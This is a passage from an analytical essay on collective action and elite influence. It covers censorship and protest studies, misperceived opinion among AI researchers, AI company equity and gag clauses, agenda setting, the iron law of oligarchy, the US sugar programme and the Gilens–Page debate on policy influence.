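Chinese censors appear to worry more about people acting together than about what they think. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Across 85 topic areas, posts that harshly criticised the state and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together, such as protests, and removed them even when the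 posts supported the government. In a later randomised experiment, the same team submitted posts it had written itself and found much the same pattern.

The finding is good evidence of what the censors were trying to prevent, but it does not show that the deleted posts would have started protests. The government may also have had other reasons to tolerate criticism. Complaints about a corrupt mayor, for instance, are useful to the officials above him. The main study used posts from 2011, so it describes censorship then rather than now.

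### Do people underestimate how many agree with them?

The largest body of evidence on this comes from climate change. Interviewers for the Global Climate Change Survey spoke to nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Most countries had random samples of about 1,000 people aged 15 or over, according to *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024). Andre, Boneva and colleagues report in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024) that 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, and 89 per cent wanted their governments to do more.

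The interviewers also asked people what share of others in their country would give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low, and Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country. When members of a group systematically misjudge what the others believe, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* describes a later study that found a similar error about belief in climate change itself.

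People can tell an interviewer that they would give up 1 per cent of their income without having to do it. Some of the 69 per cent who said so would probably change their minds if asked for the money, so a guess of 43 per cent might be closer to what people would do. The survey also doesn't show that anyone failed to act because they guessed too low. A separate experiment by the same four economists in the United States offers some evidence of this, since Americans who learned the true level of support gave somewhat more to a climate charity.

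People also misjudge others' opinions in different ways. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys of the public and of political and intellectual elites in the United States and China, and found that all these groups tended to assume others thought as they did. A campaigner surrounded by allies may therefore overestimate her support, while undecided people underestimate it.

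### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong on 1 July 2016, Cantoni and colleagues tested the effect of telling people how many others were ready to act. Their results contradict the evidence so far, which suggests that organisers should do this.

A week before the march, researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what percentage of the other students in the study planned to. An accurate guess earned a small bonus. The true figure was 17 per cent. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students and asked everyone to guess again how many would turn up. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The table shows the results for the 1,234 students who completed all three parts, with the percentages converted back into numbers of students.

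| First guess | Told the true figure? | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Too high | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

When students heard the true figure, those who had guessed too low raised their estimates and fewer of them marched, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs and more of them marched. Both effects are the opposite of what the simple assurance story predicts.

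Only 37 students marched, so the estimates depend on a small number of people. The fall in turnout among students who had guessed too low is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though the rise in the other group is much clearer. Turnout was also self-reported. Participants in such experiments may do what they think the researchers want, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because a student who heard that the march was more popular than she thought would presumably have taken this as encouragement to go.

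Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. A large turnout is a public good, so a student who expects one can free ride on it. Students also thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And marching in a small crowd is a better way for students to show their friends how committed they are.

The result rules out treating every protest as an assurance game, though it does not refute the model. Learning that others will act reassures people who are afraid of acting alone, but it also gives them reason to think the cause can manage without them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many people are already taking part. Someone might join a march only if she expects at least 1,000 people, but stay home if she expects 100,000. People like her have an upper threshold as well as a lower one, so a cascade could stall long before it reaches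 everyone who agrees.

Whether people join a protest or stay home when they expect others to turn out probably also depends on the kind of protest. Cantoni and colleagues expect people to stay home more often when a movement has gone on for years under a government that tolerates some dissent, as Hong Kong's then did. They expect people to join each other more in a single confrontation that will either bring down a dictator or crush the movement. They also cite a study of Chilean students, who were more likely to protest when their peers did, but such studies cannot separate the effect of expecting a crowd from that of learning when and where to go.

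Early signatures on a public letter by AI staff could make their colleagues either more or less likely to sign. A company can punish ten signatories more easily than a thousand, so each signature makes the next one safer. But the thousand-and-first signature also adds less to the letter than the eleventh did. An organiser might therefore do better to publicise how many colleagues share a worry than how many have already signed. Learning that her colleagues privately agree gives someone less reason to fear looking foolish, without giving her a reason to think that enough people have already signed.

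### What AI researchers think their colleagues think

At least two surveys have asked researchers in AI-related fields both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the field that develops software to handle human language. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents guessed that 47 per cent would agree.

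Researchers also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought that private firms had too much influence over AI. Some 74 per cent held this view, but the average guess was more than 15 points too low. However, they were well aware that their colleagues were divided about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. About 58 per cent thought that understanding its risks and benefits should be a significant priority, and their guesses reflected a similar split.

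These respondents were about 5 per cent of the researchers who qualified, and nearly three-quarters of them were academics. This matters for the question about private firms, because 82 per cent of the academics thought the firms had too much influence, compared with 58 per cent of those in industry. Michael and colleagues suggest that the high share of academics in the sample may explain part of the gap between the guesses and the answers.

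*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They were much better at predicting which lines of research their colleagues favoured. Perhaps researchers discuss their projects more openly than their fears and forecasts, though the survey cannot show this. Roughly two-thirds of respondents seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Nearly all respondents were recruited through one online forum, so the sample may not represent the field.

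Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither focused on the staff of frontier developers. No published survey appears to have asked those staff both whether they would support a slowdown and how many of their colleagues they think would, so it is hard to tell how much of the silence inside the companies comes from staff misjudging their colleagues' views.

Some of this inaction may come from disagreement. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked thousands of AI researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning threats such as human extinction, and 87 per cent of respondents thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. Respondents could name only one worry, so many more may have been concerned about a catastrophe without putting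 it first. In the 2022 survey, 36 per cent thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a disaster at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But a researcher who worries more about misinformation than extinction won't join a campaign to pause AI just because she learns that others are willing to.

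## How do executives and politicians gain freedom from those they answer to?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully observe. Shareholders depend on executives in this way, and voters on politicians. Staff have less formal power over executives because they do not appoint them, but executives still need staff to do the work.

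Many principals also face a collective action problem, because watching the agent is a public good. Suppose a chief executive is wasting $20 million on a pet project, and an investigation costing $1 million would stop it. A shareholder who owns 1 per cent of the company would save only $200,000, so she would rather somebody else paid. By Olson's condition, only a shareholder with more than 5 per cent would pay for it alone.

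Even a large shareholder may be unable to do anything with what she finds. Some technology companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, have issued shares that carry ten votes each alongside ordinary shares that carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds ordinary shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is

10*s* / (1 + 9*s*).

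This exceeds one half when *s* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had roughly 13 per cent of Meta's shares and about 60 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders could sell their shares but could not dismiss him. They have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he has been able to defeat each proposal.

Some frontier developers work differently. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, for example. But a formal power to dismiss a chief executive can be hard to use. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

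### What a well-informed vote is worth

Voters have even less reason than small shareholders to watch the people they appoint. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most citizens would be wasting their time if they studied politics in order to vote better, because one vote almost never decides an election. This classic explanation is now called rational ignorance.

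Downs gave no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Let *p* be the chance that a citizen's vote decides the election, *q* the amount by which study raises her chance of picking the better candidate, *S* what that candidate's victory is worth to her, and *C* the cost of studying. If she cares only about her own gain, she should study when

*p* × *q* × *S* > *C*.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls to estimate *p* a week before the 2008 American presidential election. The average was 1 in 60 million, and in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter it was about 1 in 10 million. The other numbers in the table are invented. The better candidate is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, and 20 hours of study, valued at $20 an hour, raise a voter's chance of choosing that candidate by 20 percentage points.

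| | Average voter | Voter in one of the four states |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding the election | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Cost of study | $400 | $400 |
| Expected gain to herself | $0.0000033 | $0.00002 |
| Personal stake that would justify the study | $120 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected gain to the whole country | $1,000 | $6,000 |

The last row is the basis of an objection. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), points out that unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot fall much below one divided by the number of voters. The number of people who gain from a better result grows with the electorate, which roughly offsets the smaller chance of deciding it. A voter who cares about her fellow citizens may therefore have a good reason to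 vote, and by the same logic to study, however large the country.

But the average voter would have to care a lot about strangers before studying the issue was worthwhile. In the example, she would have to value a stranger's gain at 40 per cent of her own. More than half of eligible Americans vote in presidential elections, so people clearly don't act only out of narrow self-interest. Voting takes an hour or so, though, while following a dispute about how to test AI models takes much longer.

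Downs allowed that some people inform themselves because they enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to persuade other voters or lobby the government. Everyone also picks up some free information from conversation and the news. He still thought rational ignorance explained why equal votes do not bring equal influence. If everybody knew everything, no party would knowingly trade one citizen's vote for another's. Since most people know little, anyone who can afford to inform or persuade them controls more than one vote, and politicians have to take that person more seriously.

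AI researchers learn what their company's models can do by working on them, so rational ignorance does not describe them well. They could also pass some of this knowledge on to the public with little effort. Executives therefore have reasons beyond keeping order at work to influence what staff say.

### Orders, pay and equity

A chief executive who wants a model ready by Christmas can have managers assign paid staff to the job, while employees who want a delay have to organise in their spare time. Pay and promotion are selective incentives, which executives provide with the company's money rather than their own.

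AI companies also pay their staff in equity. According to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), OpenAI used profit participation units, which were capped claims on its profits, and moved in January 2026 to restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Anthropic offers stock options and restricted stock units. This equity usually vests, so employees gain ownership in stages as they stay.

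Suppose a researcher joins a company with a stock grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. If she resigns in protest after a year, she gives up $3 million. If the company has meanwhile tripled in value, she gives up $9 million. The faster a company grows, the more it costs its employees to leave, and a company may grow fastest just when they are most worried about what it is building. But a researcher who has already sold several million dollars' worth of vested shares can afford to resign more easily than most people.

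Some contracts also restrict where employees can work next. *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, a heise online article citing Business Insider, reports that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain cannot work for a competitor for up to a year after they leave, during which Google keeps paying them. Although the pay makes quitting less painful, the restriction weakens any threat by a team to take its skills straight to a rival. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce such clauses.

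### Contracts that keep people quiet

A confidentiality clause stops an employee from revealing what the company has not made public, while a non-disparagement clause stops her from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason for confidentiality, since rivals want to know how they train their models. It is harder to see how a non-disparagement clause benefits anyone outside the company.

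In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the exit agreement that OpenAI had been giving departing staff. According to the passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2024), the agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all of their vested equity, which they had already earned and which was probably worth millions of dollars. People who resign normally lose only their unvested equity. Gizmodo reported that some employees had just a week to decide whether to sign.

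Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). He also said he had not known about the provision, though Gizmodo notes that his signature was reportedly on some of the documents with such terms. But at least one former employee said that refusing to sign had cost them equity worth several times their family's net worth, according to Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*. The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

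The secrecy may have mattered as much as the money. Colleagues still at the company could not tell whether former employees said nothing because they were content or because they had signed the agreement. A former employee who wanted to challenge it could not safely ask others whether they did too.

The agreement did not last long once it was common knowledge. Six days after Vox's article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that this freed a majority of them to criticise the company. The exceptions were people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to disparage them. OpenAI also promised, in a statement relayed by Quartz, to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers.

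A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had complained in September through a formal legal channel about a clause that banned criticism for life, and says that nothing changed. On 21 October, after resigning, he published the clause, and another former employee, Sofia Liguori, described hers to the BBC. Some of their British colleagues checked their own contracts only after this, and found the same words. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. By 3 November Google had dropped the lifelong ban for new employees but had not amended existing contracts.

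British law overrides such clauses when employees report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but they have to be fairly confident of the law before relying on it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes what one employee told The Washington Post: "If it is not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

Nobody has measured how much criticism these clauses prevented. Liguori and Kirsch spoke despite theirs, and OpenAI staff have openly criticised their employer since 2024. Even without the clauses, staff could stay silent out of fear for their careers or loyalty to their team. Both companies made concessions within two weeks of the publicity, which suggests that the terms were hard to defend in public.

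### Choosing the question

Leaders usually decide what a group votes on and in what order, and this can determine the result. Suppose a nine-member board, split into three blocs of three, must decide what to do with a new AI model.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Release | Delay | Stop |
| Cautious | Delay | Stop | Release |
| All or nothing | Stop | Release | Delay |

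Members of the all-or-nothing bloc think that a short delay would let a rival take the lead without making anybody safer. If the chair wants a release, she first asks the board to choose between delaying and stopping. Delay wins by six votes to three, then loses to release by the same margin. If she would rather stop, she first asks the board to choose between release and delay. Release wins, then loses to stopping. She can get whichever result she likes without changing anybody's mind, so long as members vote for what they prefer and cannot reopen a settled question. The order matters much less in most disagreements, because they do not form a cycle like this.

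Leaders also have simpler methods. The sociologist Robert Michels studied European socialist parties and trade unions before the First World War. His *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties*, describes officials who knew the rules of a meeting better than anyone else there. They picked the right moment for a motion, worded it ambiguously and avoided discussion of awkward points. In parts of Germany, the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and the members rarely noticed.

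Executives can also gain freedom by announcing a decision only after making it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused new contract terms from the Pentagon because it did not think they ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits while he was negotiating OpenAI's own contract, which the company announced hours after Anthropic's deadline. *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* (Gold, 2026) quotes an employee who described colleagues as frustrated, and many felt the company had rushed the contract through. By then they could only ask for changes to an existing deal. They and the company's outside critics did get one change when Altman announced new wording on surveillance three days later, but the wording he posted did not mention autonomous weapons.

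### Paying one group to abandon another

A ruler can survive even when all his citizens would be better off without him. The economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explained how in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), a model of dictators who enrich themselves at their citizens' expense. In the model, removing the ruler takes two groups. One group has to propose it, and the ruler can respond before the other decides whether to join. He threatens to tax the group that proposed his removal and give the proceeds to the other group.

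Suppose a ruler takes $40 million a year more than he should from each of two regions, North and South. If North calls for his removal, he offers to spare South the $40 million this year and give it another $60 million seized from North. South can take this $100 million now or join North and save $40 million every year. If South looks only two years ahead, joining is worth $80 million, so South takes the bribe. If it looks three years ahead, joining is worth $120 million, so South joins and the ruler falls, unless he can add another $50 million from oil to his offer.

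North can anticipate this. If it expects South to take the bribe, it never challenges the ruler, who keeps taking $40 million from each region without paying anyone. An outsider might see two quiet regions and conclude that people were satisfied. The model implies that such rulers last longer when they have income from oil or foreign aid and when their opponents are impatient. It also assumes that the ruler can act after one region moves and before the other does. If the regions can commit themselves at the same time, he has no opportunity to bribe either of them.

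The Pentagon's dispute with the AI companies resembles the model in some respects. After Anthropic refused the terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the label in court, and that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to those Google accepted over some employees' objections. The company that objected first was penalised, and a competitor got a contract. If all the companies had refused together, the Pentagon would have found them much harder to replace. However, this does not show that officials set out to divide the companies. Some companies may have found the terms acceptable anyway, and Altman said he had been trying to calm the dispute.

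OpenAI's exit agreement similarly threatened to penalise whoever spoke first, but it did not give their equity to colleagues who stayed loyal.

### The iron law of oligarchy

The many could try to overcome all of these disadvantages by forming their own organisation. Michels thought workers had to do this, since they were defenceless against their employers when isolated, but he also thought that the leaders of any such organisation would end up ruling its members. This claim became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

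He argues that ten thousand people cannot run anything by discussion, so they need delegates, whom they watch closely at first. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a representative could not open negotiations with employers until every member had signed a written authority. Some early English unions chose their delegates by lot. But as an organisation grows, the work requires more legal and financial knowledge, and the members, who have neither the time nor the training to check it, make do with summary reports. The officials become full-time professionals, and before long nobody else knows how to do their jobs.

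A leader whom nobody can replace can win an argument by offering to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament disagreed with ordinary party members over a general strike and resigned their seats. Voters re-elected all but three. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 was similar, although he had been fired.

Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." His evidence for calling this a law is weaker than his description of how it happens. He drew mainly on socialist parties and unions in a few European countries, and he explained away the cases that didn't fit. When leaders gave in to their members, he called it a pretence meant to keep younger rivals out. But members who get what they asked for have some power, whatever their leader's motives. Michels himself accepted that members could replace their leaders, even if they could never do without leaders.

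The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it over several years for their book *Union Democracy* (1956). AcaWiki's summary, *Union democracy*, calls the book an extended rebuttal of Michels and describes a union with two active internal political parties. The printers regularly voted their leaders out of office.

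A party out of office wants the incumbents' jobs, so it has a selfish reason to read the accounts, find the incumbents' mistakes and tell everyone about them, which ordinary members will not do. Ostrom's farmers similarly watched their neighbours to protect their own water. Lipset and his colleagues also thought the printers' way of life helped. Printers worked odd hours and so tended to socialise with each other, which let them exchange news outside the leadership's control. They were also well paid, so a defeated official could go back to the print shop without losing much income or status.

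Few mass organisations have these advantages, and one example cannot show how often others could acquire them. AI researchers have several of them. They are well paid, many know each other socially, and one who lost a staff association election would have a good job to return to. A body that claimed to speak for the public on AI would have far more members, most of whom would never meet and would know little about what its leaders did.

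## Does the political record show the organised few beating the many?

The American sugar programme is the standard example of a policy that gives a few people a great deal at a small cost to everyone else. It limits sugar imports and sales in the United States, which keeps the price up. The government also lends money to sugar processors, who can repay the loan with sugar instead of cash. They do this if the price falls too far, so the loan rate acts as a minimum price. Congress set up the current version in 1981 and has renewed it several times.

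In 2022 American buyers paid more than twice the world price for refined sugar. The table shows who gained and who lost, according to *Sugar Program* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| | Sugar farms | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 14,000 | About 333 million |
| Yearly effect on the whole group | Gain of $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion | Loss of $1.0 billion to $3.4 billion |
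| Yearly effect on each member | Gain of $100,000 to $190,000 | Loss of $3 to $10 |

The largest 1 per cent of farms plant a quarter of the acreage. If the gains are proportional to acreage, each of these roughly 140 farms gains between $2.5 million and $4.8 million a year from the programme. By Olson's condition, such a farm could sensibly hire a lobbyist alone, while no consumer would spend an afternoon trying to save $10.

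Sugar users, including food manufacturers, lose roughly $1 billion a year more than producers gain, so the country as a whole is worse off. Poor households bear a disproportionate part of the loss, because sugar takes up nearly four times as large a share of their spending as it does for rich households.

These estimates are rough because they rest largely on three studies spread over two decades, and the losses vary with the world price. GAO's *Sugar Program*, an earlier report from 2000, put the cost to sweetener users at $1.5 billion in 1996 and $1.9 billion in 1998. The gain per farm assumes that processors pass everything on to farmers. This average also counts a farmer who rents from three landlords as three farms, so the typical grower may gain more. But even if the figures were wrong by a factor of ten, a farm would still have a far larger stake than a consumer.

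Some of the losers are well organised too, which is a bigger problem for the textbook story. Makers of sweets and chocolate buy a lot of sugar and have lobbied against the programme for decades. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that the confectionery workforce was 31 per cent smaller in 2020 than it would have been without the programme. Yet in 2025 Congress raised the loan rate for raw cane sugar from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound. The growers have some advantages besides being few. Farmers grow sugar in at least 14 states, which elect 28 senators, and the growers only have to defend an existing law.

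### Who asks for regulation?

The economist George Stigler built a general theory from cases of this kind in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, not to protect the public as many people assumed. An industry may want cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitutes, or official help in fixing prices. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new company start flying major routes since the board was created in 1938.

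Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their business, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

The economist George Stigler thought elections did little to stop industries from winning regulation that favours them. A traveller who dislikes high fares cannot vote on fares alone, since one election settles thousands of questions and she may care more about the others. An airline can spend all its political money on the one question that matters to it. Politicians need both votes and money, so they have reason to listen to the airline. The economist Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976 by pointing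 out that politicians also lose votes when prices rise, so they will usually stop short of giving an industry everything it wants.

Airline deregulation later became a problem for the theory. In 1978 Congress began to remove controls on fares and routes, although most of the large airlines objected. The theory implies that an industry able to obtain regulation should also be able to keep it.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to tell such cases apart in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether people expect the benefits and the costs to fall on a few or on many.

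| | A few people bear the costs | Many people bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| A few people benefit | Interest-group politics (labour law, with unions against employers) | Client politics (sugar) |
| Many people benefit | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety rules) | Majoritarian politics (state pensions) |

Olson's theory predicts that the few will win in client politics, and also in entrepreneurial politics, where a law would help many people at the expense of a few. Wilson noticed that such laws pass anyway. They usually need a policy entrepreneur, who takes up the cause of a large group that has not organised.

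Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the car industry over safety, and General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life. When this came out, the company's president had to apologise to a Senate committee. Congress passed a national car safety law a few months later. Millions of drivers benefited without joining anything. Nader gained a career and a reputation, but few drivers would have wanted these enough to do the work he did.

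Wilson's table describes disputes better than it predicts them. Sugar falls under client politics if one considers consumers, but under interest-group politics if one considers chocolate makers. Campaigners can also move an issue to a different category by persuading people that they have something to lose.

### 1,779 policy questions

Individual cases cannot show how often the few win, because people write about the notorious ones. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence across many policies in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens had collected 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a particular policy change, and he checked whether the government made each change within four years. It made 588 of them, or 33 per cent.

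From the answers, he estimated how much support each change had among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, who were richer than nine in ten Americans. Gilens and Page called the first group average citizens and the second economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and combined them into a single score:

ln(*F* + ½*f* + 1) − ln(*O* + ½*o* + 1).

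*F* and *f* are the numbers of groups strongly and somewhat in favour, and *O* and *o* are the numbers strongly and somewhat opposed. Because the formula uses logarithms, a tenth ally adds less than a second.

They then estimated how closely each group's support was linked to a policy's adoption, first for each group separately and then for all the groups together. A larger coefficient means a stronger link.

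| | Taken alone | Taken together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Considered separately, each of the three groups seems to get its way more often than it would if its views had no influence. The second column shows that average citizens' support has almost no estimated effect on whether a policy is adopted when the support of elites and interest groups is held constant. By contrast, the predicted chance of adoption rose from about 18 per cent when a fifth of the elites favoured a change to about 45 per cent when four-fifths did. Among the interest groups, business groups had a coefficient of 0.43 and mass-membership groups had one of 0.24.

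Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens mostly get what they want when richer people happen to want it too. Several news outlets reported that the study had shown America to be an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not drawn that conclusion.

The finding about elites does not really test Olson's theory, because the richest tenth of American adults number about 25 million and so face a collective action problem of their own. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns (2026) points out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much together. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their data could not show it. The interest-group result bears more directly on whether organising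 gives a group more influence.

### What the critics found

Average citizens and elites agree about most policies. Their levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors that the two estimates shared. Bashir (2015) found that the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 policies, and that average citizens got the outcome they wanted on 47 per cent of those. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reports the same figure. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* cites Branham's presentation of this work in answer to the popular version of Gilens and Page's finding, that a majority who disagree with the elites "generally lose".

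However, 47 per cent is a worse result for average citizens than it looks. Two-thirds of all the proposed changes failed, and Bashir notes that average citizens were more likely than elites to oppose change when the two disagreed. They should therefore have won more than half of these disputes simply because most changes failed. For instance, if they had opposed the change in 60 per cent of the disputes, they would have got their way about 53 per cent of the time under a government that made a third of the proposed changes at random. The shortfall suggests that elites had some advantage, although 185 cases are too few to be sure.

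Bashir also pointed out that the model with all three groups explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. When neither average citizens nor elites favoured a change, it still happened 23 per cent of the time. Much of policy therefore seems to depend on something other than what elites want. The 7 per cent figure doesn't refute the model, because a group can have real influence over outcomes that depend mostly on other things.

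Bashir's other main objection was statistical. He created artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of 0.41, more than half that of the elites, and analysed it much as Gilens and Page had analysed theirs. In more than 20 per cent of trials, the method wrongly estimated citizens' influence at almost zero. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5 per cent of his artificial datasets, choosing those in which each group's coefficient, when estimated separately, was close to the one in the real data. Those separate coefficients largely determine the joint ones, so Bashir had in effect selected the low estimates. Without this filter and another step that shrank the true coefficients, fewer than 1 per cent of trials gave a result near zero. Gilens had the stronger argument on this point, but it does not affect the count of who won the 185 disputes.

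A separate argument, with the political scientist Peter Enns, was about what influence means. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Suppose 60 per cent of the middle class and 75 per cent of the affluent favour one change, while 30 per cent of the middle class and 45 per cent of the affluent favour another. Support is 15 points higher among the affluent for both changes, but a government that listens to either group will prefer the first.

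Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), replied that this kind of agreement is not enough. A bus passenger may be going where she wants, but she cannot steer if the driver changes his mind. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), answered that the affluent advantage Gilens reported came from only 5.1 per cent of the policies. If the middle class had done equally well on these, about 20 outcomes would have been different over more than two decades. But this count gives a major tax law the same weight as a minor regulation, so 20 outcomes could matter a great deal.

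In a later reply to their critics, which Election Law Blog quotes, Gilens and Page repeated that less well-off Americans had "essentially no influence over what their government does".

### Why the data cannot settle it

In 2026, Enns raised a more basic objection. Gilens had tried to separate the influence of rich and poor by looking at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns showed that this method can make a group with influence look powerless.

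| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 35% |

Support among the poor appears to make no difference, because the chance of adoption averages 35 per cent whether a fifth, two-fifths or three-fifths of them favour a proposal. But of A and B, which the affluent like more than the poor do, the one with more support among the poor has the higher chance of adoption. The same is true of C and D. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears in the whole.

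The real data contained 723 policies with a gap this large. Gilens's method gave coefficients of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns adjusted for the higher starting chance of adoption for proposals that the affluent liked more, the figures became 0.33 and 0.31. He also created artificial data in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method again showed almost no influence for the poor.

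This does not prove that politicians listen to the poor, because two different rules would each produce every figure in the last column of the table. The first takes half of the support among the affluent and adds 15 points, ignoring the poor. The second takes a quarter of the two groups' combined support and adds 10 points, plus a further 10 for A and B because something else favours them. The table cannot show which rule the government used. Enns ran into the same difficulty with artificial data in which he had made policy follow only the affluent, and his corrected method wrongly showed the poor having influence too.

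He concluded that opinions overlap too much for Gilens's data to show whose wishes policy follows. He thinks the 2014 estimates have a similar weakness because they depend on a correction for shared survey error that he believes was too large. When he treated the public as one group, its opinions predicted policy about as well as the positions of business groups did. On a common scale, the coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The gap between the public and business could be due to chance.

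Research outside this dataset is mixed. Wouter Schakel (2021) in the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen in Norway found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent more closely, but both used the kind of comparison that Enns criticises. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington (2013) compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer people were less well represented. In a systematic review, Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard (2024) found that results depended heavily on researchers' choice of statistical model. It is therefore plausible that the affluent have somewhat more influence, but the evidence falls well short of showing that average citizens have none.

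### Does lobbying work?

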